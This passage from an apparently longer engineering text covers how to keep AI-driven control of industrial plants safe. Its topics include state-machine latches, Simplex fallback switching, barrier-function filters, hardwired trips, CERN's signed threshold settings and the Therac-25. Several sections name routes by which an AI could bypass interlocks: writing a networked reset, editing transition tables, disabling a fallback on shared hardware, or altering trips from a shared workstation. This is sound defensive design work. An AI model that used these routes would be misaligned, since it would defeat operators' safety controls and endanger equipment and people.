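Their random machines had no guards or physics, so a path counted as "valid" if all its steps existed. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues added guards, interlocks and a simulation of four connected tanks with pumps. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 51. GPT-4o-mini failed half of its runs with a worn pump. In that scenario it switched on all the equipment it should have, but also the worn main pump, and 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary. It chose a suitable state but added actions that didn't belong to that state. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the model to the equipment that the chosen path permits.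 A stricter design would let the model choose only the state and have a fixed table set the pumps and valves.

### Rollback on a cyclotron

In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) tested automatic rollback on a large machine, the Injector 2 cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The cyclotron accelerates protons along a widening spiral. In April and May 2025, a reinforcement-learning agent tuned 14 of its settings, mostly the currents in magnet coils, making one adjustment about every ten seconds.

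The researchers added their own interlock to the machine's standard protection. It acted when beam losses were too high, when measurements of the beam's timing were invalid, or when the extracted current differed from its nominal value by more than 20%. The software then restored the last valid settings with a small random change, so that the agent would not keep oscillating around the same point. If the beam did not recover in the time allowed, a second interlock halted the agent until the current had stayed within 20% of its nominal value for at least 40 seconds.

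The interlock acted 88 times across the main training runs in five configurations of the machine, but only 7 of these came after the agent had learned to tune reliably. It did not act at all during the overnight tests that followed, when learning was switched off. The count ranged from 0 to 51 per configuration, so an engineer could not use one configuration to predict how often the interlock would act in another.

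The halt ended without a person resetting it. This is reasonable for a lock that stops only the AI, especially as the standard protection remained in place and the agent trained at a beam current of 20 microamperes, about a hundredth of the machine's usual maximum in these tests. Automatic release would be a poor rule for the tank's trip, because a normal reading after the heater goes off doesn't show that the fault has gone. Even for a lock on the AI, it allows the same failure to recur all night. A counter can prevent this. For example, three rollbacks in a day could latch the tank's proposal machine until an engineer has looked at the log.

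The experiment also exposed a weakness in a separate reset routine, which moved the cyclotron to random settings before each attempt for the agent to correct. At currents above 300 microamperes, some of these settings triggered interlocks before the agent had acted. The researchers narrowed the range of settings and reduced the largest step. Any routine that writes to the plant, including one that restores old values, needs the same checks as the AI's proposals.

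### Selectors that settle conflicts

Selectors can change which controller is in charge without storing a mode at all. A MIN selector passes on the smallest of its inputs, and a MAX selector passes on the largest. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains them with a cow barn whose only actuator is a fan. Carbon dioxide must stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. Each of the three limits has its own controller, and the selectors combine their outputs:

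fan speed = max(a, b, min(50%, c))

Here a is the speed requested by the carbon dioxide controller, b the speed requested to keep the barn below 20 °C, and c the speed requested to keep it above 5 °C. On a cold day with many cows, a might be 70% and c 30%. The fan then runs at 70%, and the barn becomes too cold. Skogestad's rule is to put the selector for the most important limit last, closest to the actuator, so that it overrides the others. Controllers that are not selected need anti-windup, and noisy measurements can make the selectors switch rapidly back and forth.

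Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, replaced each controller in such a network with a language-model agent. Fixed selectors settled every conflict between the agents by priority, regardless of what the models wrote. Nogueira and Skogestad tested the arrangement on four simulated days of barn ventilation, using a small model that ran on one consumer graphics card and acted every five minutes. Rosenthal notes that the demonstration covers only this case.

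The selectors guarantee which request takes effect, but not that it is sensible. If the carbon dioxide agent mistakenly requested 100%, the MAX selector would pass that on and chill the barn. If the agent mistakenly requested 0% when the air was foul, the fan would follow one of the other agents. The input that protects the most important limit should therefore come from an ordinary controller.

For the tank, a MIN selector could take the smaller of the AI's requested heater fraction and 0.05 × (85 − y), where y is the thermometer reading in °C. The second input allows full power up to a reading of 65 °C and none above 85 °C. Even if the AI asked for full power forever, the tank would settle near 76 °C. At the normal operating temperature of 70 °C, the second input allows up to 75% power, far more than the 42% the tank needs, so the selector doesn't interfere.

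### Where state machines break

*A missing transition.* A gap in the table may mean that nobody thought of an event, although in theory a gap means that the event can't happen in that state. The tables for the tank have no row for a power cut. If the power fails during a trial and the PLC restarts in idle, the trial gains may still be in its memory, even though the program that was counting the 30 minutes has lost its record of the trial. The tank would then make its next cold start with uncommitted gains. To prevent this, designers can keep the proposal's state and the old gains in memory that survives a power cut, and add a transition from on trial to rolled back at every restart. For events that still have no row, the program can raise an alarm and trip.

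The mode is inferred from measurements, so a faulty sensor can make it wrong. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 70 °C just before the trial with K = 0.08. The program raises the setpoint to 71 °C, the reading doesn't respond, and the controller keeps adding heat. The tank warms by almost 1 °C per minute and would pass 95 °C after 26 minutes if the separate switch did not cut the heater at 90 °C. No transition in either table applies during this time, because the mode is "holding" and the reading stays within 3 °C of the setpoint. Another rule would catch the fault by rolling the trial back if the reading has not begun to follow the setpoint after five minutes, when the tank is still below 75 °C.

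Adding such rules for every possible fault is generally difficult. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that a supervisor is easy to compute when it can observe every event, but that the problem is intractable in general when it can't. If two events look the same to the supervisor, it has to allow for both and for everything that could follow from either. Adding a sensor that tells the events apart, such as a second thermometer, often costs less than the analysis.

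In the tank's table, the path from tripped through idle and heating to holding is valid, and a language model asked to restore production would probably propose it. A program that checks only whether each transition exists would accept the whole path, including the reset. The table therefore has to record who may cause each event, and the program has to verify the source of each event. If the reset is a value in the PLC's memory that any computer on the network can write, a latch gives little protection against an AI on that network. A button wired directly to the PLC is better. The program should respond only when the button goes from released to pressed, because otherwise someone could tape it down and every trip would reset itself.

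An AI that can edit the transition table could add a transition from tripped straight to heating, or lengthen the time before a failing trial ends. Because the table determines when every other rule applies, it should be kept with the limits file, where the AI cannot edit it. Systems that redesign mode logic can still propose a new table, but a new table changes the controller's structure and needs a new safety argument. For the tank, a program can help by checking all 20 combined states to confirm that no sequence of events leads to a trial in idle, heating or tripped mode.

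## Switching back to a trusted controller while a new one runs

The tank's state machine rolls back trial gains once the reading is more than 3 °C from the setpoint. That is early enough because the tank warms slowly and the old gains have a long track record. A faster plant, or a controller with a new structure, needs a more exact rule for how long the new controller may keep control, such as the one the Simplex architecture provides.

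### Upgrading a plant that can't stop

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, used anecdotes from industry to explain the need for switching back to a trusted controller. In one, a research department improved a product's yield on a pilot plant with new setpoints and a small change to the processing sequence. The line manager kept these changes out of the factory because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had shut the process down.

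The standard protection against computer failures was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority, but this doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old ones outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox and proposed combining controllers that differ in design but meet the same safety requirements.

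Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to feedback control. They demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. The architecture has three parts:

- The new controller normally runs the plant. Nobody has verified it.
- The fallback controller is simple and verified, and may perform less well.
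- The decision rule, also verified, checks the plant in every control period and switches to the fallback controller while recovery is still possible.

The safety argument depends only on the plant, the fallback controller and the decision rule. It holds whatever commands the new controller sends, and therefore for every control law k. An AI could replace the tank's PI formula with a neural network without the engineers having to redo the argument.

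The untrusted controller can be a person. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes over from the pilot just before a crash into the ground becomes unavoidable. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn and the aircraft dived. The system rolled it level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a system still requires some confidence in the main controller. A poor new controller would leave the fallback in charge much of the time.

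### Recoverable sets and the switching test

A plant can be within its limits even when no controller can keep it there. For example, a trolley that can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s² must stop before the 10 m mark on its track. If it is at 9 m and moving towards the mark at 4 m/s, it is still within the limit, but no controller can stop it in time.

The recoverable set R contains the conditions from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within every safety limit from then on. For the trolley, the fallback is full braking. Stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so a trolley at position s moving towards the mark is recoverable if

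s + v²/4 ≤ 10

At 4 m/s it needs 4 m, so it is recoverable up to the 6 m position. Switching at 6 m would be too late, however, because the decision rule runs only at intervals. The rule therefore has to ask whether the plant will still be recoverable after one more control period under the worst command the new controller could give:

F(x, u) ∈ R for every possible command u

where x is the plant's present condition and F(x, u) is its condition one period later. The plant must also stay within its limits during that period. If the test passes, the plant will be recoverable at the next decision. If it fails, the fallback takes over at once, while the plant is still recoverable. A plant that starts in R therefore never leaves it, provided the model is right.

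Suppose the trolley's rule runs every 0.1 s. In that time, a trolley at 4 m/s under full acceleration travels 0.41 m and reaches 4.2 m/s. Stopping from 4.2 m/s takes another 4.41 m. The total is 4.82 m, so the switch must happen by the 5.18 m mark.

Hobbs and colleagues test the command the new controller has actually given instead of the worst one it could give. If that command is to hold a steady 4 m/s, the trolley needs only 4.4 m and may continue to 5.6 m. This gives the new controller more room, but relies on the motor carrying out exactly that command until the next decision.

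For the tank, the fallback can be the old PI controller, restarted with its usual accumulated error of 5,000 °C·s. At high temperatures it turns the heater off, so the tank cools. If the decision rule runs every 10 seconds, it has to allow for 40 seconds of full power, because the reading is already 30 seconds old. The switch to the old controller must therefore happen at a reading of about 91.9 °C. The temperature then falls a few degrees below 70 °C before the old controller brings it back to 70 °C.

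### An ellipsoid as the recoverable set

Few plants have a recoverable set as simple as the trolley's. The usual substitute is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases while the fallback controller runs. A common choice is

V(x) = xᵀPx

where x now lists how far each measured quantity is from its resting value, and P is a symmetric matrix chosen so that V is positive everywhere except at rest. The conditions with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. Engineers scale P so that the ellipsoid lies inside every safety limit and the fallback's commands stay within what the actuators can deliver. Because V can't increase, the fallback never leaves the ellipsoid. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) describe a method in which an optimisation program computes both P and the fallback's gains. Engineers have used it for systems as complicated as automated F-16 landings.

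Suppose the trolley's fallback parks it at 5 m with the acceleration

a = −0.16(s − 5) − 0.9v

A suitable ellipsoid, in this case an ellipse, is

(s − 5)²/25 + v²/4 ≤ 1

Under this fallback, the left side changes at a rate of −0.45v², so it never increases. The ellipse just touches the 10 m mark, and inside it the fallback never needs more than 2 m/s². Checking the condition takes only a few multiplications, but the ellipse excludes all speeds above 2 m/s, even though full braking could recover a trolley at 5 m moving at up to about 4.5 m/s.

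### Filters that alter a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the new controller's command completely. A safety filter instead applies the permitted command closest to the one requested. Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For a plant that obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter chooses the u nearest to the requested command that satisfies

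∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The plant may therefore approach the boundary, but only more and more slowly, and it can't cross it. Each point of the safe set must also have a possible command that satisfies the inequality, so finding a suitable h is the hard part.

For the trolley, h = 10 − s − v²/4. With α(h) = 2h, the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration:

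a ≤ 4h/v − 2

At 4 m/s, the filter allows full acceleration at the 2 m position and none at 4 m. At 5 m it requires braking at 1 m/s², and at 6 m it requires the full 2 m/s². The Simplex rule allows any command until 5.18 m and then brakes fully. The filter is gentler but intervenes sooner. A larger α would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt.

The two methods also leave the plant in different places. If a faulty controller keeps commanding full acceleration, the filter lets the trolley creep towards the 10 m mark, whereas a fallback controller can take it back to 5 m. A filter can work without a fallback controller, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend having one in case the filter finds no permitted command.

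Hobbs and colleagues say that filters remove the abrupt changes of a switch. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly and wear out actuators. Both claims can be true because a filter that responds smoothly to the plant's condition still passes on noise in the measurements.

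### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to control two machines. One was a pendulum that a motor balances upright by turning a horizontal arm. Its 769-parameter network had learned the task in simulation. The fallback was a conventional linear controller whose recoverable set was an ellipsoid.

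The two controllers shared one chip but ran under separate operating systems. The monitor checked the pendulum every 2 ms, computing xᵀPx in at most 0.38 microseconds, and also checked that new commands were arriving from the network on time. The complete path through the network took 0.29 to 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms control period. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum before the network resumed control.

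The monitor checked the pendulum's current state but did not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs this prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, which gave them a margin. Their experiments showed no failures from the omission, which is good evidence that it was safe for that pendulum, but a trolley that switched only at 6 m would have no such margin.

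The other machine was a rover driving along a corridor. No equation described every obstacle, so the researchers replaced the ellipsoid with three zones based on distances from a laser scanner. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and stopped the rover in the inner zone. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 100 ms cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover where necessary, and the rover finished the course.

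### How far ahead the rule must look

The switching test is only as reliable as its model of the plant. If the trolley's motor keeps pushing for 0.2 s after the switch and the model omits this, a trolley that switches at 5.18 m and 4 m/s stops at 10.86 m.

Jäger and colleagues measured this problem on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path. They repeatedly reversed the main controller's steering and let the decision rule respond. In simulations that matched the model, looking one period ahead (0.05 s) kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot it did not. Adding up the results for three fallback arrangements on three circular paths gives:

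| Look-ahead | Switches to the fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

A longer look-ahead makes the rule switch earlier, which leaves room for wheel slip and slow actuators. The researchers found the right length by experiment, so the result on the real robot is not a proof. They suggest including wheel slip and actuator delay in the model used to compute the recoverable set. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms period, so computing time was not an obstacle.

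### A fallback controller on separate hardware

Early Simplex systems ran the new controller, the fallback controller and the decision rule as programs on one computer. Abdi and colleagues point out that an operating system crash can stop both the fallback controller and the decision rule. An AI that can change other software on that computer might also disable them.

In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) put the fallback controller and the decision rule on a separate chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers configure for one task. They controlled a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The sensors and the motor connected only to the FPGA side. The main computer read the measurements from the FPGA and wrote its proposed command into the FPGA's memory. The decision rule then sent either that command or the fallback's to the motor, so even someone with full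 control of the main computer could only propose commands.

The FPGA also timed the main computer's control program, whose running time in steady operation varied by only about 0.6 microseconds. If extra code made the program take longer, the FPGA switched to the fallback before the pendulum had moved abnormally. The protection assumes that only authorised engineers can reprogram the FPGA, so an AI with access to the FPGA's configuration tools could defeat it.

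Abdi and colleagues found a way to do this with one processor. In each control period, the fallback controller runs first and places its command in the actuator's buffer. The new controller runs next, and the decision rule replaces the fallback's command with the new controller's only if the new command is safe. If the new controller or the decision rule hangs, the actuator uses the fallback's command. If the fallback has not finished by the latest time it would in normal operation, which is before its deadline, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer from read-only memory. This works only if the restart is fast enough for the fallback to run before its deadline.

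### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the certified sets are conservative. The smaller the set, the sooner the rule takes control from a new controller that may be doing nothing wrong. Jäger and colleagues enlarged theirs by computing in advance where every group of starting conditions could lead, which took about 100 minutes per fallback controller on a laptop. They also let the rule choose between two fallbacks with different recoverable sets. In simulation, the robot could then stray 0.44 m from its path on average before a switch, compared with 0.39 or 0.41 m with one fallback. But a larger set leaves less room for errors in the model, and all three violations at the 0.50 s look-ahead occurred with two fallbacks.

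The trolley can easily end up switching repeatedly between controllers. If the new controller always commands full acceleration, the rule brakes at about 5.18 m. After 0.1 s of braking, the trolley passes the test again, so the rule returns control and the trolley accelerates. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The pendulum's monitor switched to the fallback when xᵀPx reached 1 and returned control only once it fell below 0.1. The rover's monitor used a latch, so a person had to re-enable the network after a stop.

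Unnecessary switching also affects whether people keep the protection on. The F-16 system's requirements ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. During the system's development, one pilot predicted that a single false activation would lead pilots to turn it off.

A plant that can't simply stop can still have a safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can circle in a clear area, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. The recoverable set then contains the conditions from which the fallback can reach that circle or orbit. The fallback won't work if the equipment it needs is broken. Full braking can't save a trolley without working brakes, and no action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could save their simulated acetone plant once its condenser had lost cooling. If engineers can't verify any fallback for a plant, Simplex gives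 them no basis for trying an untrusted controller on it.

A harder problem is that the switching rule can depend on the same sensors as the new controller. Abdi and colleagues explicitly assume that faults don't alter sensor readings. If the trolley's position sensor reads 1 m too low, the rule switches 1 m too late and the trolley can stop at 11 m. Nesti's rover had this weakness too, because its network and its monitor both used distances from the same laser scanner.

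A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy.

The decision rule can also check its inputs, but engineers must decide what it does when a check fails. The F-16 system stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. That choice relies on a pilot who can fly the aircraft. For the tank, it is better to turn the heater off. But neither controller nor the decision rule would detect a thermometer stuck at 70 °C, so the tank still needs a hardwired trip with its own thermometer.

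## Hardware interlocks that software cannot change

The hardwired trip on the heated tank consists of a thermometer, a relay and a contactor, which is a heavy-duty switch in the heater's supply cable. These parts are connected by wires and none of them receives commands from a computer, so they act the same way whatever the controller, the fallback controller or an AI requests.

### From the thermometer to the heater

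The trip has its own thermometer, separate from the controller's and wired only to the relay. An engineer sets the trip value on the relay itself. While the reading stays below that value, the relay lets a small current flow to the contactor, where an electromagnet holds the switch closed against a spring. When the reading reaches the trip value, the relay interrupts the current and the spring opens the contactor, cutting power to the heater.

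The controller varies the heater's power through another device on the same cable. The heater runs only if the contactor is closed and the controller commands heat, so the controller can't switch the heater back on after a trip.

An electrician latches the trip by routing the electromagnet's current through a small contact that opens along with the contactor. When the tank cools, the relay closes again, but the circuit stays broken at this contact until a person presses a reset button that bridges it. If the tank is still too hot, the relay is also open, so the button has no effect.

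The spring makes a power cut safe, because a blown fuse, a cut wire or a loose connector stops the current just as the relay would, and the heater goes off. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". They also choose a relay that treats a broken thermometer wire as a high reading. On a gas-fired heater, compressed air can hold the fuel valve open against a spring, so the valve shuts if the air supply fails.

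*Beam Loss Monitors at LHC* (Dehning, 2016) describes the same principle at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27 km particle accelerator near Geneva. The beam is allowed to run only while the beam-loss system sends an active signal. If the system loses power, the signal stops and the accelerator goes to its protected state.

Some equipment, such as an emergency cooling pump, needs power to bring a process to a safe state. For this equipment, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires a backup power supply and monitoring that detects a broken circuit or a loss of power.

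De-energising a contactor does not open it if its contacts have welded together. Engineers can install two contactors in series, so that either one can cut the power, and test both at intervals.

### The tank's trip value

The tank must never exceed 95 °C, and the worst the controller can do is demand full power. At 92 °C and full power, the tank warms at

(−(92 − 20) + 120) / 600 = 0.08 °C per second

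Suppose the trip is set at 92 °C, its thermometer reads 30 seconds late, like the controller's, and the contactor takes up to 5 seconds to open. The tank can then keep warming for up to 35 seconds after it passes 92 °C. At no more than 0.08 °C per second, that adds at most 0.08 × 35 = 2.8 °C, so the tank stays below 95 °C.

The gain, the integral time and the setpoint don't appear in this calculation, so changing them can't take the tank past its limit. Neither can a new control law or a controller output stuck at full power. A bad gain can still cause too many trips.

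The argument does use numbers that describe the equipment and its surroundings, and it can fail if they change. Suppose an engineer adds a second heating element to shorten the warm-up, which changes the 120 in the tank's equation to 160. At 92 °C, the tank now warms at about 0.15 °C per second, and it reaches about 97 °C before the power goes off. The problem doesn't show up in normal operation, because the controller still holds the tank at 70 °C.

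A tuning change can also invalidate the argument if the trip shares the controller's smoothing filter. If more smoothing delays the signal by another 60 seconds, the tank warms for 95 seconds after passing 92 °C and exceeds 99 °C. CERN's engineers had to allow for a similar effect when they fitted delay filters to 64 beam-loss monitors, which then needed new thresholds (Holzer, 2010, *BLM Thresholds*).

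Even with the original equipment, the calculation assumes a full vessel in a room at 20 °C. Repeating it for other conditions gives:

| Condition | Peak with the trip at 92 °C | Highest safe trip value, in whole degrees |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 94.7 °C | 92 °C |
| Room at 30 °C | 95.3 °C | 91 °C |
| Vessel two-thirds full | 96.0 °C | 90 °C |
| Second heating element | 97.0 °C | 89 °C |
| Shared filter with 60 s of extra delay | 99.0 °C | 87 °C |

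A trip value of 90 °C is low enough for either a hot room or a partly filled vessel, but if both can happen at once, the value has to be 89 °C. The engineer can't keep lowering it for extra safety, because the controller sometimes overshoots the setpoint. With a permitted setpoint of up to 80 °C, a trip value of 87 °C would leave only 7 °C for overshoot.

### Separation from ordinary control

IEC 61511 allows a plant's owner to build the ordinary control system to the same standard as the safety instrumented system. If the owner doesn't, the safety system must be separate and independent to the extent needed to preserve its integrity. The two systems may still exchange information, and they may share a device if a failure of the control system can't compromise the safety function.

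Sharing a sensor is riskier, because one stuck thermometer can cause the overheating and disable the trip at the same time. The standard forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

Separation also makes frequent tuning practical. Building everything to the safety standard would remove the need for separation, but almost nobody does this. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, explains in a company podcast that the owner would have to approve and document every setpoint change as a change to a safety system, which would make most plants impossible to run. An AI that revised a setpoint every ten minutes would create a formal safety modification each time.

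The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, describes four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No equipment or connections |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation |
| Common | The controller that runs both programs |

The 61508 Association calls the air gap a legacy concept, reports that integrated systems are increasingly common, and warns that cybersecurity risks increase with integration. On a shared workstation, the software for retuning the tank might also open the safety program, so that only a password prevents an AI from changing the trip. An owner who lets an AI use the control workstation can avoid this by keeping a separate workstation for the safety system.

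Other rules in IEC 61511 limit what anyone can write to the safety system. Operators' screens must not allow changes to the safety system's program. If the control system must send values to the safety system, the connection should accept only specific ones. Sensors with their own settings need protection against remote changes, unless a safety review allows those changes. The standard also calls for a manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the safety logic.

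According to Kenexis, the only commands that control systems routinely send to safety systems are bypasses, which disable a trip, and resets, which clear one. Either would be dangerous under an AI's control. For the tank, both can be physical switches. The AI can learn whether the trip has acted from a connection that only carries data out of the safety system.

Larger plants usually need programmable safety controllers because hundreds of relays would be hard to maintain. Many have a key switch that blocks new programs when it is in the "run" position. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant and could reprogram them because someone had left the key switches in the "program" position. The key protects the program only if staff turn it back to "run" and remove it, so the controller should raise an alarm whenever the key is not in the "run" position.

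The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 already restricted AI inside the safety logic. It allowed engineers to configure a general-purpose PLC for safety based on the PLC's past record. To use it at the second of the standard's four integrity levels, they had to show that the system used neither AI nor dynamic reconfiguration.

Leaving out a connection is often simpler than restricting it. In the trapped-ion laboratory at Duke University, for instance, the agent had no connection to the oven that supplied the atoms. If a valve has to be turned by hand, an AI can recommend turning it but can't do so itself.

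An independent protection system must also be able to override the ordinary control system. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes one at ATLAS, a large LHC experiment. The ordinary control system prepares the detector to take data, while a separate safety system with redundant parts can put the equipment into a safe state whatever the control system is doing.

### Protected settings at the Large Hadron Collider

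The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has far too many thresholds for engineers to set each one by hand. About 3,600 detectors around the ring measure particles that escape from the beam. The system compares each detector's measurements over 12 time windows, from 40 microseconds to 84 seconds, with thresholds that depend on the beam's energy. Roderick, Sapinski and colleagues (2011), in *Handling of BLM Abort Thresholds in the LHC*, put the total at about 1.3 million thresholds. If a measurement exceeds its threshold, the system requests a beam dump, which removes the beam from the ring.

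Sliwinski, Charrue and colleagues (2009), in *Management of Critical Machine Settings for Accelerators at CERN*, note that some interlock settings are fixed in hardware and nobody can change them remotely. Other settings need calibration with a real beam, so CERN protects them with digital signatures. A change goes through these steps:

1. An expert logs in and requests a new value.
2. A server checks that this expert may change this setting. Each expert can change only settings in their own field, and no user has access to everything.
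3. The server computes a signature from the new value and a secret key, which never leaves the server.
4. The computer next to the equipment receives the value and the signature, and checks them with a matching public key.
5. If the signature is missing or doesn't fit the value, the computer rejects the change.

After an expert signs a value, anyone can send it to the equipment, but changing even one digit would invalidate the signature. An AI with ordinary write access could therefore deliver an approved limit but couldn't create a new one.

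Each computer relies on a configuration file that lists the settings that need signatures, and deleting this file would bypass part of the protection. CERN therefore tests for missing files and compares the values in the equipment with those in the central database. According to Dehning, the beam-loss system requires this comparison every 24 hours. If the comparison is overdue or fails, the system blocks the next beam.

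Sliwinski and colleagues designed the signatures to prevent operational errors on the normal route for changing settings. Their paper doesn't test the scheme against an attacker who looks for another route. A physical barrier would help against such an attacker. Slides from CERN (2007) propose a switch on the circuit board that has to be in the right position before the processor can store a new threshold table.

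#### Thresholds that can only go down

CERN also separates adjusting a beam-loss threshold from setting its maximum. The value in use is

applied threshold = factor × master threshold

and the settings database doesn't allow the factor to exceed one. Experts can therefore make a detector more sensitive than its master threshold requires, but never less.

Holzer gives figures for the superconducting magnets. If escaping particles heat a magnet too much, it quenches, meaning it stops superconducting, and it takes 6 to 10 hours to cool again. In 2010, the master threshold for these magnets was three times the estimated quench level, and the usual factor was 0.1, which put the applied threshold at 0.3 times the quench level. If someone raised the factor to one, the highest value permitted, particle losses could quench a magnet before the system removed the beam, which would interrupt operation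 for hours. Short losses would have to reach about 100 times the quench level or more to damage the magnet, far above the master threshold.

The slides describe the factor as giving the operations team some freedom to tune thresholds, but only a small group of beam-loss experts could change it. The scheme was still in use in May 2024, when Morales and Salvachua reported a factor of 0.6 for the collimators, the blocks that absorb stray particles, in *Increase of the RS12 thresholds in IR7*.

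Changing a master threshold takes more work. Roderick and colleagues describe a procedure in which the team first reproduces the old values with the program that computed them. The team then modifies the program, explains the change in writing and gets approval from the people responsible for the affected systems. Two experts must sign the new table electronically. Afterwards the team checks that only the intended thresholds changed. The researchers say the values depend largely on human judgement, which automatic tests can't replace.

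CERN added some of these safeguards only after outside criticism. In June 2008, auditors found the electronics and overall design sound, but the protection of threshold values against tampering and human error inadequate. A follow-up in July 2009 still listed the procedures for changing thresholds as a particular concern. By September 2010, those procedures were mostly complete, according to Holzer.

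The tank could use a simpler version of the same scheme. An engineer would set the relay's maximum trip value at 90 °C, and operators could select a lower one for a product that spoils in the heat. An AI could propose the lower value, because the worst result would be needless trips. Raising the maximum would require an engineer to do a new calculation and adjust the relay with a screwdriver.

### Therac-25

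The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how the machine's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, moved safety functions from hardware into software.

The computer in the earlier Therac-20 made the machine more convenient to use, but the hardware could work without it. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on the computer and decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards. One part of the software let the operator change the interlock limits.

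AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

The older Therac-20 had the same programming error that Leveson and Turner connect with the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the effects and nobody was injured. AECL learned of the error in the Therac-20 only after the Therac-25 accidents. Although the machines also differed in other ways, the comparison is strong evidence that hardware can limit the harm from a software fault that testing has missed.

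AECL first tried to correct individual faults. In February 1987, after a second overdose in Yakima, Washington, the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. The final changes included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. AECL also added an independent position sensor for the turntable, which had to be in the correct position before the beam came on. Unlike the software corrections, which each dealt only with a known fault, the shutdown circuit protects against faults that nobody has found yet.

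The radiation had been so intense that it saturated the machine's own dose sensors, which showed a low dose instead of an overdose. A protective sensor therefore has to work under the conditions it is meant to detect, which may be far outside the normal range. Even with independent wiring, a thermometer for the tank's trip would be useless if it gave no reliable readings above 80 °C.

Leveson and Turner warn against reducing the accidents to one cause, and they also criticise AECL's testing, its handling of complaints and its trust in calculated probabilities. But they clearly advise keeping the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware safety devices and often controls the ones that remain. If the tank's contactor opens only on a command from the PLC, an error in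 the PLC program can stop it from opening, even though the contactor itself is hardware.

### What hardwired protection costs and what it misses

Every part added to a trip system can fail and stop the plant unnecessarily. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) reports that failures in the protection systems themselves caused roughly 14% of the LHC's beam dumps in 2012. About two-thirds of these came from the quench detection system, because radiation disturbed its electronics. The experiments lost time, but no failure that led to beam loss damaged any component, even with more than 100 megajoules stored in the beam.

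Voting among sensors can reduce needless trips without weakening the protection. With three thermometers on the tank and an interlock that trips when any two read too high, one faulty high reading doesn't stop production and one stuck thermometer doesn't prevent a trip. Dehning lists voting among the techniques that improve both safety and availability. Voting doesn't help if all three thermometers fail for the same reason, such as deposits from the same liquid.

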